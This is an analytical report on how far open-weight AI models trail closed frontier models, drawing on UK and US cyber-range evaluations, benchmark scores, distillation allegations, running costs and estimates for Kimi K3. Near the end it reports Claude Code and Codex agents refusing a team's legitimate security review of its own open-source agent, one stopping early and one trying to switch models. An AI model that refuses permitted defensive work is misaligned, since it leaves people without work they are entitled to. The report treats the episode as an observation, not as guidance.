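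Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests why K3 got further than GLM-5.2. In tests of long attacks, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but never solved a challenge. K3 was better at keeping track of its earlier steps and at recovering when an approach failed. On Irregular's hardest set, which requires original research into software flaws, K3 made progress but had no verified solutions. K3's advance over GLM-5.2 therefore seems to owe a lot to its ability to keep working through long tasks, though it still lacked some of the specialist skill of the best closed models.

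### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, moved open-weight models closer to the spring's closed frontier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare its ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, had announced five months earlier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in publicizing the dangers of a rival's freely available model, but CAISI's separate assessment, which the paper quotes, also found that GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model most capable at hacking.

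Epoch AI has a version of its index for cyber security alone. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, around the time of Claude Opus 4.6. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, instead compare "today's best" open-weight model with closed models of six to seven months ago. Counting back from 23 October, when they wrote, gives late March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview. By that count, the lag was about four to five months on the day GLM-5.3's weights came out.

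Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model was about as good as Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Claude Fable 5, on three new ranges. These have better defences than "The Last Ones", which had become too easy for GPT-5.5 and the Mythos models and so no longer distinguished the best closed models from each other.

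The details below come from *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) and *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). Each run had a budget of 200 million tokens.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with basic protections, 23 steps | Completed 3 of 10 runs, average step 20 | Completed 2 of 10 runs, average step 19 |
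| Doing Life Advanced: the model starts outside the network | Completed 1 of 10 runs | Completed none, best run reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy: a well-secured network with no planned route | Completed none of 12 runs | Completed none of 12 runs |

Counting from Anthropic's release of Fable 5 on 9 June, K3.1 Pro was 4.5 months behind when it went on sale and 4.9 months behind when its weights came out. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. Open-weight models at that distance can now do much more, because the closed models of the spring made some of the largest jumps AISI has measured.

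The best closed models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved the hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The open-weight K3.1 Pro was far behind on that range, but Moonshot AI reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public coding test, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A buyer who saw only the coding scores might conclude that the open-weight model was ahead at long computer tasks. However, hacking a secure network also requires skills that ordinary programming does not.

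Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. That fits the recent lag of seven months or less. Both Astra models were available by the start of December 2026, so if that lag holds, an open-weight model should solve Zero Energy by early July 2027.

### How much ten runs can show

Long tests are slow and expensive, so evaluators run each model only a few times. The 95% interval for a model's true success rate is 7% to 65% after three successes in ten runs, and 3% to 56% after two. The Doing Life result is therefore compatible with K3.1 Pro being clearly better than Mythos 5, clearly worse or equally good. The models' similar average number of steps makes a very large difference less likely, but Faisal notes that AISI does not rule out a modest one.

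K3.1 Pro failed all 12 attempts at Zero Energy, but that doesn't mean it could never succeed. A model that solves the task one time in five would still fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. However, the contrast with the Astra models is too large to be explained by this kind of chance.

These uncertainties affect the lag because they could change which closed model sets T. If K3.1 Pro were really somewhat weaker than Mythos 5 and closer to GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April, the lag when K3.1 Pro's weights came out would be 6.4 months instead of 4.9. The lag would also be 6.4 months if GPT-5.5 could have done as well as Mythos 5 on the new ranges. Comparing K3.1 Pro only with Mythos 5 gives the latest date by which a closed model had reached this level.

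More runs would narrow the intervals but would not make the test networks more realistic. No one defended these networks, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. These omissions matter a lot for estimating the danger to a real company, but less for estimating the lag, because open-weight and closed models faced the same undefended networks. They would matter more for the lag if one group set off many more alarms than the other.

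### Refusals, deliberate cuts and distillation

Closed models often refuse to help with hacking, and an evaluator who counts only completed tasks will score a refusal as a failure. The institutes avoid most of this problem because developers gave them versions of the closed models for capability tests without the external filters that normally block such requests. In CAISI's tests, the models still had the refusals developers had trained into them, so some closed models' scores may be slightly low.

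An independent evaluator who tests only the public versions could find a later T and a shorter lag, or no lag at all. If GPT-5.5 refuses half of the tasks, for example, it may score below a less capable open-weight model that refuses fewer. That might be the right comparison for a security team choosing between products, but it is misleading for a government that wants to know how fast hacking skills spread.

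Refusals rarely interfered with tests of open-weight models. V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's short tasks, mostly ones that involved figuring out how an existing program works, and AISI retried them. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack. K3.1 Pro refused nothing in AISI's tests.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks, which also complicates the comparison. AISI's December tests did not measure that skill separately, so K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5 at moving through a network and still be much worse at exploiting a newly found flaw. Its lag on a test such as ExploitBench would partly reflect Moonshot's choice, so it would not be a reliable sign of the model's general ability.

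Distillation could also make an open-weight model weaker at hacking than at other work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as an explanation for K3's results. Closed models block requests for working attacks, so their answers to such requests would be rare in any data another developer collected from them. A model trained heavily on those data would gain the closed models' programming skill but much less of their hacking skill. The institutes did not test this idea.

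CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by 4.3 months in hacking and 6.1 months overall, the opposite of what would be expected if distillation generally left open-weight models weaker at hacking. Hacking is also well suited to reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether an attack worked, and developers who train this way don't need a closed model's answers. Distillation may still explain part of K3's weakness on ExploitBench, but neither institute has published an overall score for K3 that would show whether its lag in hacking was unusual.

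For the same reason, the cyber results can't be used as a general estimate. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its July analysis, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* relied on outside data for the general figure of four to eight months. PortBench tests long tasks outside hacking, but it covers only one kind of programming. A comparable test of research or office work would need tasks that take an expert many hours, an agreed budget, and a result that the evaluator can check, all of which the cyber ranges already have.

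## Why benchmark scores can overstate general usefulness

Most buyers care about a model's general usefulness, meaning how well it does tasks its developer did not train it for, over hours of work, at ordinary settings, at a tolerable price and with a tolerable amount of supervision. Benchmarks measure this only indirectly. In August 2026, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the agent tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They thought this was partly because Anthropic had better software around its model, and largely because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

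If benchmark scores overstated every model's usefulness equally, the estimated lag would not change. The estimate is too short only if scores overstate the usefulness of open-weight models more than that of closed ones. Scores can overstate the usefulness of closed models too. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Nathan Lambert (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 3, which had excellent benchmark results but attracted little use as an agent.

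### Training for the tasks that benchmarks contain

Developers run reinforcement learning in environments, each consisting of a set of tasks, software in which the model can attempt them, and a program that checks the results. A programming benchmark has the same parts, so a developer can build environments that closely resemble it. Cloutier and colleagues say this form of benchmaxxing makes it easy to raise scores on public benchmarks.

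A model that practises fixing bugs in projects with good automatic tests can gain a narrower skill than its score suggests. It learns to find the right file, make a small change and rerun the tests until they pass. In a real job, the project may have no tests, and the customer may have asked for the wrong change. The choice of projects also matters. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that SWE-bench draws heavily on one project, the web toolkit Django, so a developer could raise a model's score by teaching it how Django works.

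Developers can also buy environments. According to Lambert, the leading American developers pay very large sums for new ones, and developers slightly behind them, often in China, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. He expects Chinese developers to keep up on any benchmark that someone can turn into an environment. But the industry's focus shifts every 12 to 18 months, and closed developers have begun to train models for accounting, law and healthcare, where useful data is harder to get than public code.

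If he is right, the lag should be shortest on well-established tests. O'Grady (2026) found in *Open and Closed* that a model from the Chinese company MiniMax matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified after one month, and that DeepSeek matched it on GPQA Diamond after three. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were five to eight and a half months behind that spring. O'Grady warns that developers report most of these benchmark scores themselves, which could also make the lag look shorter.

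Developers choose which test results to publish, and this can add to the overstatement. Moonshot announced K3 with results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 12 tests of agent work, 12 of vision, 8 of coding and 3 of knowledge and reasoning. None measured advanced mathematics or work with very long texts. When Epoch AI tested K3 on the research problems in FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

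However, training on tasks that resemble a benchmark also helps with similar real work, including much everyday programming. Lambert expects open-weight models to stay close to the frontier in coding because developers can train on public code and check the results automatically. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says Chinese developers focus only "slightly more" on benchmarks than American ones, because a reputation for keeping up helps them raise money and win users.

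Some results also count against the idea that open-weight models do well only in programming. K3 came first on a benchmark of legal tasks from Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms. It met 94.6% of the marking criteria, compared with 93.6% for the runner-up. Law is one of the fields where Lambert had expected open-weight models to struggle.

### How distillation works and what it transfers

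Distillation gives a developer another way to add particular skills quickly. As Helen Toner (2026) explained to the US Senate, Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. A "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" gives to every possible answer:

loss = average of −Σ q(i) × ln p(i)

Here q(i) is the teacher's probability for option i, and p(i) is the student's. If the teacher gives a picture a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 25% chance of showing a lynx, the student learns that a cat is more likely and that the two animals look alike.

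Closed language models usually return only text, so the student's developer sees which token the teacher generated but not how likely the alternatives were. In the formula, q becomes 1 for that token and 0 for every other, and the loss reduces to −ln(p), the ordinary loss for predicting text. Distilling a closed model therefore means fine-tuning on text it generated, which Toner describes as a way to create synthetic training data.

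AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and used GPT-4o mini to translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

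Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows how unevenly skills transfer. DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher for several smaller Qwen models, with these results:

| Model | MATH | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
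| Student with 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter student was less than five points behind its teacher, R1. It was more than 20 points behind on the harder AIME and on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The gap on MATH was smaller partly because R1 had nearly reached the maximum score, but a buyer who saw only the MATH results would still think the two models were almost equal.

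Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general. The developer chooses which questions to send to the teacher model, and the student model improves most on similar ones. The student may also learn how the teacher works when things go smoothly but not how it recovers from mistakes, especially if the developer keeps only the successful attempts. Developers who want a capable agent still need reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own mistakes.

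### The dispute over how much distillation explains

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make the most serious allegations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, partly through intermediaries that hid who was asking. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

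If that allegation is true, Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last weeks of K3's training, most likely post-training, unless Moonshot had earlier access. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and took the model offline for part of that time. Its answers therefore can't explain K3's architecture or most of its pretraining. The advisory also lists older Claude and GPT models that Moonshot could have used earlier.

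Some of the advisory's details about DeepSeek are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 did not come out until August. GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. For example, the American company Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded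 accusations against China* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, though she had not read the American reports.

Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

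People also disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese developers had published genuine innovations. After K3's launch, Lambert judged that distillation of American models had contributed to it "at most … to a relatively small degree". Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison company Arena, told The Information that K3 cast doubt on the view that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones.

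None of them offers a measurement. Epoch AI makes the most careful attempt, but calls its own evidence patchy. It guesses that distillation could let a developer reach a broad set of skills with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Frontier developers had roughly ten times the resources of their poorer rivals. If distillation cut the computing power a developer needed by two thirds, a tenfold disadvantage would still be more than threefold.

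The reported volumes are large enough to matter. Epoch AI says that developers can distil R1 with about four billion tokens and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But token counts don't show how many months distillation saved. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without the distilled data, then compare the results on tasks the data didn't cover. Moonshot and its rivals could run that experiment, but outsiders would need access to the data.

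### What an equal score costs

Many models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. Moonshot ran K3's launch benchmarks at maximum effort, which is a reasonable way to measure the most a model can do. But most users choose a lower setting for everyday work because maximum effort is slow and expensive.

Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model both score 70% on a test, but the closed model writes 20,000 tokens per task and the open-weight model, at maximum effort, writes 80,000. The example below uses the output prices of Claude Opus and GLM-5.2 and assumes both write 60 tokens a second.

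| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 70% | 70% |
| Tokens written per task | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $25.00 | $4.40 |
| Cost per task | $0.50 | $0.35 |
| Time per task | 5.6 minutes | 22 minutes |

The open-weight model is 82% cheaper per token but only 30% cheaper per task, and the user waits four times as long. If it were set to write only 20,000 tokens too, it would cost nine cents, but its score might fall well below 70%. It could then match a closed model that is several months older.

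A model's score can depend heavily on how many tokens it uses. In Lyptus Research's hacking tests, giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens improved its performance by the equivalent of ten months of progress. scaling01 says that K3 still reasons less efficiently than American models, and that none of Moonshot's launch benchmarks measured this. K3 came third on an extended set of *New York Times* Connections puzzles, but cost more to run there than Fable 5. Latent Space reports similar complaints that Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max was wordy and used many tokens.

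Input tokens also add to the cost of running an agent. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach (2026) replaced the model in his usual programming harness, Claude Code, with K3. Over 115 requests, K3 processed 13.64 million input tokens and generated only 82,307, because the harness resent much of the same text with each request. The session cost $7.18. The same traffic would have cost about $11.96 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $23.92 with Fable 5.

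Writing accounted for only about $2 of the estimated Opus bill. A model that takes more steps to finish a job therefore costs more, even if each reply is short. Dubach did not repeat the work with Claude, so he couldn't tell how many steps it would have taken. Opus 4.8 would have cost the same as K3 if it had needed 40% fewer tokens of each kind, and Fable 5 if it had needed 70% fewer.

A model with a lower price per token can still cost less overall when it uses more tokens. In AISI's long simulated attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro could have used dozens of times as many tokens as Claude Opus and still been cheaper. Developers of closed models also publish results at maximum effort, so an analyst who uses a lower setting only for the open-weight model would overestimate the lag.

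### The same weights in a different harness

A harness controls which files an agent sees, how it runs commands, what instructions it receives and when it stops. These choices can affect results more than training does. The model card for an experimental agent model, *msr agentic ptb opus max*, reports that an addition to the harness helped more than the trained weights did. The addition fixed a problem with the agent's working folder and supplied a set of instructions.

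The harness a model runs in can change which model is more useful to users. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than GPT-5.2 but was better to use, which Cloutier and colleagues attribute to the quality of Claude Code. OpenAI's rival product, Codex, was still comparatively crude. Because the scores understated how useful Opus 4.5 was, a lag estimated only from them would be measured from the wrong model.

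K3's results differ by situation. It scored almost the same on DeepSWE with Moonshot's harness and a standard one, but Moonshot listed sensitivity to the surrounding software among K3's limitations, along with a tendency to do more than the user asked. Dubach noticed some of this in his own use. After a slow start, though, K3 handled files and tools well enough in a competitor's harness that he forgot he had switched models.

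The number of attempts also varies between published results, as O'Grady points out. If a model solves a task with probability p and the harness lets it try n times, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves 40% of tasks on one attempt would solve 87% with four independent attempts, if something can pick out the right answer. A benchmark's grader can do this, but a person using the model at work often has to check all four answers.

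Running every model in the same harness makes the comparison fairer, but doesn't show how useful each model is in the product its customers use. Closed developers may have a growing advantage there. Interconnects predicts that they will train on feedback from people who use Claude Code and Codex for real work. Open-weight developers see much less of how people use their models, because other companies run them.

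### Small error rates over long work

Two models can have similar scores on short tasks and be far apart on long ones. Suppose a job has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability r, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is r^n:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |

The gap between the models grows from 8 points to 24. If a person needs half an hour to repair each failed job, the less reliable model requires about 12 more hours of repair work for every 100 long jobs. At ordinary wages, those hours cost much more than the tokens in Dubach's session.

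The calculation underestimates agents that notice and correct their own mistakes. K3 was better at this than GLM-5.2 in Irregular's hacking tests. But a model that corrects itself less often than its rivals falls further behind them as tasks get longer. AISI likewise found GLM-5.2 further behind on a long attack than on short tasks.

Outside hacking, most of the evidence comes from experienced users. Lambert found open-weight models less robust with long texts, and when using them as agents he had to clear their working memory and start afresh more often than with Claude or Codex. Dubach found Opus better than K3 at dealing with ambiguity and at knowing when to stop. Neither ran a blind test, so habit could have influenced their judgement. But their complaints are consistent, and short benchmarks with clear instructions would miss these weaknesses.

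### Lambert's case against one number

Lambert argues that an index compresses too many uncertainties and weaknesses into one score. His main example is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to Wing VC's *Kimi* (2026), K3 scored 57.1 on it in July, 2.8 points below Fable 5's 59.9. If one test counts for 10% of such an index, a model that scores 30 points lower on that test loses only three index points. Small gains on the other tests can make up for that loss, and the index score will then show no sign of a serious weakness.

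While working on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, Lambert advised against averaging results across tests. With separate scores, a buyer could see that a model was good at programming but poor at long documents. Separate scores would not give a single estimate of how many months the model trails the frontier, but a buyer with a particular job in mind doesn't need one.

scaling01 defends the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, because it concentrates on work that people pay for and its rankings agree well with users' experience. For general capability, scaling01 prefers the ECI. Lambert himself admits that he has no obvious way to improve the index. His objection is strongest when analysts apply an index score to work unlike the index's own tests.

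### Opus 4.5 as a marker

In Interconnects' *Some ideas for what comes next* (2026), Lambert also proposed measuring the lag without benchmarks, by watching for when an open-weight model becomes as useful in an agent harness as Claude Opus 4.5 was in Claude Code in late 2025. Opus 4.5 made Claude Code dependable enough that many programmers changed how they worked. Willison describes coding agents at that time as going from "often-work to mostly-work". Lambert expected an explosion in use if such an open-weight model were available for as little as $5 a month.

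When Lambert wrote in late May 2026, five to six months had passed without an open equivalent to Opus 4.5 by his marker, and he guessed the wait would be closer to 12 months or more. Yet Kimi K2.6 had already passed Opus 4.5 on the ECI and on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, after 4.8 months.

By August, Cloutier and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 and K3 "genuinely capable of many of the same coding and agentic tasks" that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, they thought nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. If K3 met Lambert's standard when its weights came out on 27 July, the lag was 245 days, or 8.1 months, which is more than three months longer than the benchmarks had suggested.

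The standard is hard to apply precisely. A model can do many of the same tasks as Opus 4.5 without doing them as reliably. Dubach preferred Opus 4.8 and Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5, but this doesn't settle the question because both models are newer and better than Opus 4.5. A fair trial would give programmers K3 and Opus 4.5 in the same harness, without telling them which was which.

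Adoption also depends on price, marketing and the quality of the product. Lambert observed in May that even Google had no real competitor to Claude Code and Codex, and took this as a sign that open-weight developers would struggle to produce one. But Google had strong closed models and far more computing power than Moonshot, so a company can lack a competitive product for reasons other than a weak model.

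### What usage data add

People have begun to use open-weight models heavily. Cloutier and colleagues report that the hosting company Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Wing VC says American developers' share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from about 70% to 30% in a year.

These figures show that many buyers find the models good enough for some uses, but they don't establish equal quality. The Fireworks comparison uses dates almost five months apart. Token counts also rise when agents reread text. In Dubach's session, K3 read 166 tokens for every one it wrote. OpenRouter's customers also aren't typical, and Epoch AI notes that most Claude users probably don't use it through OpenRouter.

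A share of tokens is also different from a share of spending. If American models cost five times as much per token as the others, 30% of the tokens would account for 68% of the spending. Buyers who pay that much more presumably get some added benefit from those models.

Different jobs may explain both the heavy use of open-weight models and the preference for closed ones. Interconnects expects open-weight models to spread fastest in repetitive automation, such as processing the same kind of document thousands of times. A company can test a model on that one job, then adjust the harness and fine-tune the weights until the results are good enough. Someone who brings a new problem to an assistant every hour can't do this, so they depend more on how well the model handles unfamiliar work.

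A benchmark can understate how useful an open-weight model is for repetitive jobs, because it tests the model as released, before a company adapts it. Faulty software can also make a model seem worse than it is. Lambert mentions complaints that Qwen 3.5 was much worse in use than on benchmarks, but adds that errors in Alibaba's own service may have caused some of the model's strange behaviour.

A capable model is also useless for a job it refuses to do. *Open models, open harnesses, open security* describes a team that wanted to check its own open-source agent, OpenWorker, for security flaws. Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol both refused. One stopped early, and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. The team then made progress with the review using Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which scored lower than the best closed models in the institutes' hacking tests.

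## Kimi K3: one model, several estimates

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. By the next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) had placed it third on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Observers disagreed widely about how far K3 trailed the frontier. The table lists the main estimates, including Raschka's from December.

| Source | Measure | Compared with | Lag |
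|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose | Fable 5, which beat K3 on 22 of them | 1.2 months |
| Artificial Analysis | Intelligence Index, 57 points | Fable 5 | 1.2 months |
| Raschka | Progress Index | GPT-5.5 | 3.1 months (95 days) |
| Lambert | Overall judgement | No single model | 3 to 5 months |
| scaling01 | Preliminary ECI, 155.5 points | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
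| Zvi | Preliminary ECI, between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | OpenAI and Anthropic | 6 months |
| Zvi | Overall judgement | No single model | At least 4 months, median 6 |
| Greenblatt, as reported by Zvi | Mathematics without written reasoning | Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 | About 8 months |

Moonshot and Artificial Analysis published scores without converting them to months. For both, the table uses the 37 days from Fable 5's release to K3's announcement as the lag. Raschka's figure ends at the release of the weights, 11 days after the announcement.

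### Results on individual tests

K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count it also outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. All three closed models were very recent. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had come out 49 days before K3 was announced, and OpenAI's Sol a week before. But Moonshot said in its announcement that K3 trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall, and it admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience".

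Some of the closest results depend on the scoring method. On ProgramBench, a test of writing whole programs, Moonshot reported 77.8 for K3, 77.6 for Sol and 76.8 for Fable 5. Latent Space's *Kimi K3 2.8T-A50B* (2026) reports that Ofir Press, one of the benchmark's creators, objected to how Moonshot calculated these scores. Moonshot averaged how much of each program worked, but Press recommends counting only the programs that work completely. A model that gets every program 78% right would score 78 by Moonshot's method and zero by Press's.

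Artificial Analysis described K3's overall result as comparable to those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. K3's announcement came 84 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so treating K3 and GPT-5.5 as tied gives a lag of 2.8 months on the Intelligence Index instead of 1.2.

K3 also did well on AA-Briefcase, the private test of long business projects, where Artificial Analysis gave it 1543 Elo points, second only to Fable 5's 1574. At that gap, Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons. The questions are secret, so leaked answers probably don't explain K3's score. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run on this test than Opus 4.8, although it cost about half as much per task across the whole Intelligence Index.

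K3 had no lag in some areas. Arena, which asks people to choose between two models' work, ranked K3 first for front-end code, the part of a website that users see. According to The Decoder, K3 scored 1679 there and Fable 5 scored 1631. The same article says K3 got about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems right, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models got close to 90%. Tests run within days of K3's launch therefore put its lag at zero for front-end code and more than seven months for FrontierMath, where it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro.

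### What the preliminary ECI score implied

Epoch AI had no official ECI score for K3 at launch, so scaling01 estimated one in two ways. scaling01 first converted K3's Intelligence Index score of 57 to an ECI score of 158.3, using the usual relationship between the two. When early results from Epoch AI arrived, scaling01 calculated the score from individual benchmarks and got 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2.

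At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, the 2.8 points between the two estimates equal about 2.4 months of progress. K3 apparently did better on the Intelligence Index, which heavily weights agent and coding tasks, than on a broader set of tests. But the evidence is weak because both estimates were very uncertain.

K3 scored 155.5 points, just above GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. GPT-5.4 Pro was therefore the first closed model to score at least as high, which gives a lag of 4.4 months. If K3 had scored very slightly lower, GPT-5.3-Codex would have been the first, and the lag would have been 5.3 months.

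Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major AI releases, wrote that K3's preliminary ECI was between those of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and took this to mean that K3 was six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The release dates of those two models suggest a shorter lag, since K3 was announced 5.3 months after Opus 4.6 came out and three months after Opus 4.7.

However, another of scaling01's calculations gives about six months. scaling01 drew separate trend lines through the scores of the best American and the best Chinese models and measured a horizontal distance of 6.1 months between them. K3 was almost exactly on the Chinese line, and the American line had reached K3's level by about mid-January. But no closed model on sale scored that high until GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March. Six months may therefore be the better estimate for comparing the two countries' average pace, while 4.4 months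 suits the question of when customers could first use a closed model this good.

In Epoch AI's September data, K3 trailed Fable 5 by about five points, which implies a score of roughly 157.5 for K3. This is two points above the preliminary figure, although some of the increase may come from recalculating the whole index. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released 84 days before K3's announcement, scored 161.7 in the same data. Even with the higher score, K3 therefore lagged the frontier by at least 2.8 months on the ECI.

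### Greenblatt's verdict on pretraining

The longest estimate is about pretraining alone. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt was pleasantly surprised by K3 but put the quality of its pretraining about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Greenblatt based this on "forward pass math", meaning problems solved without chain-of-thought reasoning, like those he described in December 2025. Taking "some other advantages" into account, he estimated that K3 was about eight months behind.

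The mathematics result alone suggests a longer lag. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 186 days later. If progress between them was steady, closed models reached the halfway point on about 23 August 2025:

23 August 2025 to 16 July 2026 = 327 days, or 10.7 months

The eight-month estimate therefore credits K3 with about 2.7 months of progress that the mathematics test did not show. Eight months before K3's announcement was 16 November 2025, about a week before Opus 4.5 came out, so the estimate implies that K3's pretraining is roughly equal to Opus 4.5's overall but weaker at immediate mathematics. Zvi doesn't say what K3's other advantages were, so readers can't judge whether 2.7 months is the right allowance.

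The calculation also changes if it includes Google's models. The next table shows the halfway scores from Greenblatt's December 2025 results and the earliest closed model known to have reached each one.

| | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Halfway | Earliest closed model known to reach it | K3's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem shown once | 37.0% | 45.2% | 41.1% | Gemini 3 Pro (47.1%), November 2025 | 7.9 months |
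| Problem shown five times | 42.3% | 51.2% | 46.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (46.9%), March 2025 | About 16 months |

These two lags differ by eight months, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's position relative to the halfway score barely changed. It scored 1.7 points below halfway when shown each problem once and a fraction of a point above when shown each problem five times. Both differences are smaller than the test's margin of error of about three points. Zvi's summary doesn't include K3's exact score or specify which prompt Greenblatt used, so a lag of 16 months is possible but poorly supported.

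K3 was probably well behind in this skill, since even the shortest of these lags is longer than any estimate based on a general index. It is less certain whether K3 was equally far behind in everything else a model learns in pretraining, because older models ranked very differently on mathematics than on factual questions.

### Why most of the estimates are compatible

Different starting and finishing dates explain only a small part of the range. The lags still differ greatly when every count ends with K3's announcement:

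- 37 days on the Intelligence Index
- 84 days on the Progress Index
- 133 days on the preliminary ECI
- about 327 days on immediate mathematics, assuming steady progress between the two Opus models

The estimate depends most on the choice of test. K3 came closest to the frontier on coding and agent tasks, which developers can train models on extensively with reinforcement learning. It was further behind on the ECI, which also covers advanced mathematics and other subjects, and furthest behind when it had to answer without written reasoning. We would expect this pattern if Moonshot was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining, as Zvi concluded.

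Someone choosing a model to build websites could reasonably say that K3 had caught up. A forecaster asking when a closed developer had a base model of similar quality might conclude that K3 trailed by eight months or more. Both answers can be correct because they address different questions.

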